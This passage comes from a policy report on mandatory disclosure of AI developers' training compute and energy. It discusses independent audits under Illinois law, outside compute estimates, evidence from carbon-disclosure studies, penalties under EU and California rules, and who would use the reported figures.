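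Payment is another source of doubt. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

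Companies normally pay their own auditors, and operators in the EU's carbon market pay their verifiers. But an accreditation body can suspend a verifier who does poor work, whereas nobody has that power over AI evaluators.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Similar laws in California and New York don't require an annual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits starting in 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

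The rules on auditors are stricter than Anthropic's voluntary arrangements in several ways. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a large customer such as Accenture could qualify as an auditor.

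The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and must describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows.

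The audit covers the developer's safety framework, transparency reports and related duties. These don't include compute or energy figures, so the audit doesn't assure either. Compute still matters because a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer puts a model at 9 × 10^25, the duties for frontier models don't apply to it. A careful auditor would want to see how the developer reached that number, even though the Act doesn't specifically require this.

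A law on training figures could adopt the Illinois rules on access and conflicts of interest, and add the accreditation and error thresholds of the carbon market. Since no single profession covers the whole task, an audit firm could sign the conclusion and hire engineers and AI specialists for the parts it can't judge.

### Outside estimates as a cross-check

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without access to the developer's records. Epoch AI, which publishes a large database of such estimates, uses the model-based or hardware-based formula when it can find the inputs, assuming a utilisation rate where necessary. Otherwise, it may infer the compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

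Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of about 3, its "likely" ones to within about 10, and its "speculative" ones to within about 30. For the example run, a confident estimate could therefore fall between 2 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that reported only half its compute would still be well within that margin. An outside estimate can expose a figure that is wrong by a factor of 20, but not the omission of a stage that added 30 percent to the total.

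Anthropic has provided a partial test of public estimates of training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that public estimates have typically been too high. Outsiders then needed clarification about which training the figure covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a social media clarification that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

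An upper limit for most models doesn't show how far off any particular estimate was. But if estimates tend to be too high, they are a poor way to catch under-reporting. A developer that reported half of Epoch AI's figure might be under-reporting, or it might have better algorithms than the estimate assumed. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in model capabilities, which would explain why estimates inferred from test scores are too high.

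Outside estimates of energy have similar problems. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could link only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites, out of the 15 gigawatts of computing capacity that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026. It estimated that powering those sites could cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of emissions in 2028, a range that reflects uncertainty about average power use. Such an estimate could serve as a rough check on a company total, but it can't separate training from running the models.

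Emissions estimates also depend on the accounting method. Better Data Center Project attributes Anthropic's electricity to the power plants likely to meet the extra demand, which mostly burn gas and coal. A company that used the local grid's average emissions could report much lower emissions for the same amount of electricity.

### A trial with planted errors

The best way to learn what assurers can detect is to give them reports with known errors. A regulator or research funder could recruit several developers, including at least one that rents its chips, and collect the full logs, invoices and meter readings from finished training runs. An independent team would establish the correct figures and then prepare several versions of each report, some accurate and others with a single planted error, such as the wrong power per chip, an old PUE, a missing reinforcement learning stage, or training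 labelled as customer use. The team would alter the developer's summary and job labels to match the error but leave the cloud company's records unchanged.

The organisers would assign each report at random to limited or reasonable assurance. They would also vary whether the assurers could see the cloud company's records, and whether an audit firm worked alone or with engineers and AI specialists. Because the assurers would know that some reports contained errors, they would probably be more alert than usual, and the detection rates would be closer to a best case.

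The trial could be fairly small. If limited assurance found 30 percent of missing stages and reasonable assurance found 70 percent, each group would need about 25 reports with a missing stage to give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting smaller differences, such as the benefit of adding an AI specialist, would take more reports. The organisers should record hours, fees and false alarms along with the errors found. They should also run some limited engagements with a compulsory completeness check, to see how much of the benefit of reasonable assurance that check alone provides.

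## Are mandated figures used and enforced?

People who favour mandatory disclosure usually expect that someone will use a company's published figure in a decision, and that the company will change what it does in response. Good studies of carbon reporting have found such a response, with emissions falling by about 8 percent. It is much less certain that AI developers would respond this way, and the penalties imposed for misreporting are smaller than the law allows.

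### When disclosure changes behaviour

Public policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil call this chain an "action cycle" in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a case where it worked. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it when they are deciding where to eat. Restaurants with an A gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

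The same approach failed for medical errors in American hospitals. Telling an error from bad luck can take an expert investigation, and often only a few people witness the error. Patients also choose hospitals on their doctor's advice, or have no choice, and surveys suggest most ignore the published report cards.

A review in The American Prospect quotes the book's main conditions for success. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the problem, people must be able to agree on how to measure performance, and users must have "the will, capacity, and cognitive tools to improve their choices". The reporting company must respond too. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which the book's authors founded, users' reactions have to matter to the company and reach its managers in a form they understand.

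Training figures only partly meet the first condition. Outsiders know little about training energy, but it isn't obvious that this ignorance causes much of the harm. There is also no agreed way to measure training energy yet, though agreement is possible. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for other tools when there are no agreed metrics or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee reporting. For AI, this is a reason to settle the measurement method before requiring publication.

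Fung and colleagues also distinguish policies that have some effect from effective policies, which significantly advance their goals. When American factories had to report toxic releases, total releases fell, but some companies made only "paper" changes to their definitions or estimates. An AI developer could do the same by moving part of a training run into its development figure.

### What the causal studies found

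Most studies of disclosure mandates use difference-in-differences, in which researchers compare the change in emissions at companies covered by a new rule with the change at similar companies outside it. If emissions fell by 10 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second, they attribute the 8-percentage-point difference to the rule.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) studied a 2013 British rule that made listed companies publish Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. It compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies from elsewhere in western Europe between 2009 and 2018. The British companies cut Scope 1 emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins. Companies with more sites, foreign emissions and lines of business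 cut less.

The emissions data are unusually good because they were verified under the EU's carbon market and measured the same way before and after the rule. They were already public for each site, so the rule mainly saved readers the work of adding them up. But all the covered companies were British, so other changes in Britain after 2013 could explain some of the reduction. Downar and colleagues excluded power producers, which faced a new British carbon charge, and controlled for economic growth and producer prices. They could not rule out that companies moved emissions to sites outside Europe.

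*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) gives a similar estimate for a US federal rule covering more than 6,200 industrial facilities, which together produced about half of US emissions. Facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not publish the data until January 2012. After publication, emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing theirs since 2004.

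The delay let Tomar separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing. He found no significant reduction when facilities only measured their emissions and reported them privately to the EPA. This is a reason to doubt that the EU AI Act's confidential records will reduce energy use. The evidence is weaker than for his main result, though, because he had to estimate emissions for 2008 and 2009, before the programme began.

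Tomar attributes most of the response to benchmarking, in which managers compare their facility with its competitors. Facilities made larger cuts if they emitted more than their peers for the same output, or if their owners often looked up competitors' financial reports. The effect was also larger in states with senators who favoured climate action, which suggests that companies worried about future laws. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

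Facilities certified their own reports, so some of the reported American reduction could be false. But companies also increased their capital spending, as they would if they were installing cleaner equipment, and the British study found much the same effect in verified data.

*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* by Jouvenot and Krueger, another study of the British rule, finds signs of investor pressure. Share prices rose for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and fell for those that disclosed high ones. The most likely reason for the contrast with the United States is that British investors found a company total in the annual report, while American investors would have had to assemble it from facility data on a government website. In a blog post about his research, Tomar (2023) accepts that a rule aimed at investors could cut emissions in ways other than the one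 he found.

### The dispute over the CSRD's predecessor

The Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014 is a closer precedent for the CSRD, and researchers disagree about whether it worked. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that covered companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the first reports were due in 2018. Most of the improvement came from companies that had previously done and reported little. *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility* (Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues, 2022) also found better transparency and performance in data up to 2018.

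de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?*, reply that the improvement had little to do with the directive. They point out that almost a third of the EU companies in Fiechter and colleagues' sample were British, and that Britain passed a law against modern slavery in 2015. That sample also included only one year of mandatory reporting, and the improvement it showed was in social performance, not environmental performance. de Villiers and colleagues left out British companies, extended the data to 2020, and compared 358 European companies with 470 American ones. European companies did not improve any faster. When the researchers put the British companies back in, a weak effect on social performance reappeared.

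They suggest the directive failed because it had no specific metrics, no effective assurance requirement, and weak sanctions. The CSRD at least partly fixed the first two.

Ernst, in *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD*, used data on physical outcomes (emissions, water use and waste). Ernst found that the directive had a positive effect overall but none in energy, materials and utilities, the most polluting sectors, and that it also influenced companies outside the EU. If that is right, the directive may also have improved the performance of the American companies in de Villiers and colleagues' comparison, which would then understate its effect in Europe.

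Overall, the evidence favours precise rules. The British and American programmes required specific quantities and produced similar reductions, while the 2014 directive let companies choose their metrics and produced disputed results. A duty to report training energy in megawatt-hours would be more like the British and American programmes.

### What carries over to AI developers

An 8 percent reduction would be modest in an industry that grows as fast as AI. If a developer's training energy doubled every year and disclosure made it 8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, the developer would reach any given level of consumption about six weeks later. That could still save a lot of electricity, but the developer's yearly totals would keep rising.

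Benchmarking would probably be weaker too. An American cement plant could compare itself with many others, whereas only a handful of developers train the largest models. They also buy similar chips and rent from some of the same cloud companies. Tomar found the largest reductions where facilities had started with the most varied processes, because they had more to learn from each other. AI developers also already have a strong reason to avoid wasting chip time, which usually costs far more than the electricity. If they trained more efficiently, they might spend the savings on a bigger model.

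Publishing a ranking of developers by compute could also encourage them to use more. A company gains by reporting lower emissions because almost everyone regards high emissions as bad, but a developer might be proud of a high compute figure, since investors and customers could take it as a sign of a capable model.

AI developers, however, may fear new legislation more than American manufacturers did. They face proposals on safety, data centres and electricity prices at once, and a falling energy figure would help them argue against stricter rules.

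Researchers would struggle to measure any of this because there are so few developers, and all the large ones would likely be covered, leaving no good comparison group. A study of site-level energy reporting would have a better chance because data centres are more numerous.

### Penalties in law

The CSRD sets no fines of its own, but Le Goff's claim that it imposes no sanctions is right only in that narrow sense. The CSRD's reporting duties are part of the EU's Accounting Directive, which requires each member state to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties. Under the separate Transparency Directive, national authorities must also be able to fine companies listed on EU exchanges that fail to publish their annual report, including the sustainability statement. France went further when it transposed the CSRD in December 2023, making obstruction of the assurer punishable by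 up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

The table shows the largest fines for a hypothetical AI developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue.

| Rule | Maximum fine | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| CSRD, if listed on an EU exchange | At least €10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher | €1 billion |
| CSRD, if not listed there | Set by each member state | Varies |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €600 million |
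| California's SB 253 | $500,000 per reporting year | $500,000 |

The 3 percent figure in the AI Act is separate from the cap on penalties that Omnibus I introduced, which is 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* explains that this cap belongs to the directive on due diligence in supply chains. It doesn't limit penalties under the CSRD.

### Penalties in practice

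So far, regulators have asked companies to correct their CSRD statements, usually in the next report, rather than punishing them. ESMA's figures cover only these corrections, so they may not include a fine imposed by another national authority. Companies in countries that were late to adopt the directive had no national duty to breach. A company that reports a wrong energy figure in good faith can therefore expect, at worst, some embarrassment and extra work.

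The AI Office gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission became able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine them for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information as well as for refusing to supply any. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and the Office can demand documents and test models itself.

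These powers are more useful for compute than for energy. A developer that reported half its true compute would be well outside the permitted 30 percent margin. For energy, the Office would first have to show that a figure was wrong, which is difficult when developers may choose their own method and sometimes write "N/A". Outsiders can't easily judge how actively the Office enforces the duty, because it receives the records in confidence.

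California has deliberately been lenient. CARB announced in December 2024 that it would not penalise incomplete reports in the first year if companies made a good-faith effort, and it later accepted letters from some companies in place of figures. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.05 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The state can also enforce less than it planned, because the Ninth Circuit halted both the Scope 3 requirement and a companion law on climate-related financial risk, SB 261, as Mirza (2026) reports in *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision*.

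Leniency in the first year is sensible if companies are still learning and the regulator says when it will end. It becomes a problem if companies conclude that nobody will ever check their figures.

Large fines may not be necessary, however. Under the American programme, the EPA could impose penalties of up to $37,500 a day, but Tomar notes that it had taken no enforcement action by 2023. Instead, the EPA used software that warned facilities of likely errors as they filled in the form, checked each submitted report electronically, and questioned facilities about anything odd. The AI Office could compare every energy record it requests with the chip-days reported. Such checks catch careless errors much better than deliberate omissions, so the threat of a fine still matters for deterring the latter.

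### Omnibus I and political durability

A reporting duty also has to last long enough for people to rely on it. The EU cut back the CSRD within about a year of the first reports, mostly on grounds of cost and competitiveness. In a September 2024 report on Europe's economy, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, described the sustainability rules as a major source of regulatory burden. That November, EU leaders asked the Commission to propose cutting reporting requirements by at least a quarter. The German government wanted a two-year delay for companies that had not yet started reporting.

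Businesses were divided, and several large companies, including Unilever and Nestlé, asked the Commission in January 2025 not to reopen laws they were already preparing for. Investor groups made similar appeals. According to Morrison Foerster, the Parliament at one point wanted a threshold of 1,750 employees, which would have exempted more companies than the 1,000 in the final text. The European Ombudswoman later found that the Commission's hurried preparation of the proposal amounted to maladministration, but the law still went ahead.

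The cuts hurt companies that had prepared early. A manufacturer with 800 employees might have hired staff and bought software in 2024 for a first report in 2026, and it no longer has to report. It may still find the data useful when a bank or customer asks, but a competitor that didn't prepare saved the money. Companies in the first wave that fall below the new thresholds may have built a reporting system for only three reports, or one if their member state grants the exemption. After this, an AI developer might reasonably wait to see whether a coming reporting law lasts before preparing for it.

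The argument about cost would be weaker against a duty to report training figures, because the duty would cover few companies and few numbers. The cuts also spared this kind of information more than others. Morrison Foerster notes that the revision of the ESRS was meant to favour quantitative datapoints, and large companies must still report their total energy use. But a duty to report training figures would apply to some of the richest companies in the world, and each would have a strong interest in weakening it.

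Opponents can also weaken a disclosure law by adding exceptions, which are harder to notice than repeal. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, calls this "gerrymandered transparency" and cites nutrition labeling rules that exempted restaurants. An AI reporting law could similarly exempt rented computers or experiments, which would leave most of the energy out of the reported figures.

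Weil and colleagues found that disclosure rules tend to improve when a group of users comes to depend on the information or when some companies gain an advantage from disclosing it. Others decline into "costly and irrelevant disclosure exercises".

### Who would use training figures?

The possible users want different figures, and some of them don't need anything published.

| User | What they would decide | Most useful figure | Does it have to be public? |
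|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to buy a developer's shares | Yearly energy use and emissions for the company | Yes, if the shares are sold to the public |
| Grid planners | Where to build power lines and plants | Expected peak demand at each site | No |
| AI regulators | Which models to examine | Training compute, ideally before release | No |
| Business customers | Which model to use | Energy per task, plus a share of training | Preferably, so that they can compare |
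| Researchers and journalists | Whether public claims are true | Energy and compute by stage, with methods | Yes |
| Other developers | Where their own training is wasteful | Energy per operation | Yes |

AI regulators and grid planners need only access to training energy and compute figures, so publishing them would add little for either group. Even with access, grid planners would find records of past training a poor substitute for a forecast.

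Investors are harder to predict. Raimonde and Maxwell report that many have gone quiet about climate. But electricity is a rising cost and a possible limit on growth, so investors might want energy totals for purely financial reasons. They would have little use for figures on a single model's energy use. Müller finds that some investors rely on outside estimates or their own models even when CSRD reports are available.

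Customers would mostly want to know how much energy it takes to run a model. A bank that sends a chatbot millions of requests can reduce that energy by choosing a smaller model, but the training energy has already been used. Training figures could still help the bank choose between developers, provided the developers all counted the same stages.

The case for publishing figures for each model therefore depends mainly on their use by researchers, journalists and other developers. Researchers could replace the old and misapplied numbers that now circulate, which would be useful even if no developer used less energy. Other developers might respond the most, judging by the American factories, but they are also the readers a developer most wants to keep its secrets from.

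Publishing late could ease that conflict. A regulator might receive the figures immediately and publish the energy figure a year after the model's release, when it would reveal less about the developer's current methods. The American facilities responded even though the 2010 data came out more than a year after 2010 ended.

### Signs of useful or ceremonial reporting

The number of people who look at the figures is a poor guide to whether disclosure has an effect, because a few attentive competitors can matter more than a large audience. Tomar learned from the EPA that the emissions section of its main database had just over 100,000 page views between January 2013 and June 2020, or about two per facility per year, yet emissions fell.

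Several other signs would be visible within a few years of an AI reporting law:

- **Decisions that cite the figures.** A public buyer might refuse a model with no energy record, or the AI Office might open an investigation because a compute figure looks too low. If nobody can name such a decision after three or four years, the reports are probably ceremonial.
- **Better inputs.** The share of energy figures based on measured power should rise, and the share based on default values or marked "N/A" should fall. A developer that demands meter readings in its next cloud contract is taking the duty seriously.
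- **Reductions that show up elsewhere.** If a developer reports that training took 20 percent less energy, its chip-hours or power readings should have fallen too. A reduction that appears only after a change of definition is the kind of paper change that some factories made.
- **Corrections with reasons.** Early reports will contain errors, so a complete absence of corrections would be suspicious. Developers should say whether they found a mistake or changed their method, and regulators should publish how many records they requested and how many were wrong.
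- **Use inside the company.** Engineers might compare the energy of two training methods before choosing one, or managers might set a target for energy per operation. Outsiders would seldom see this directly, but an assurer could ask for the planning documents of a recent run and check whether the energy figure appears in them before the run began.
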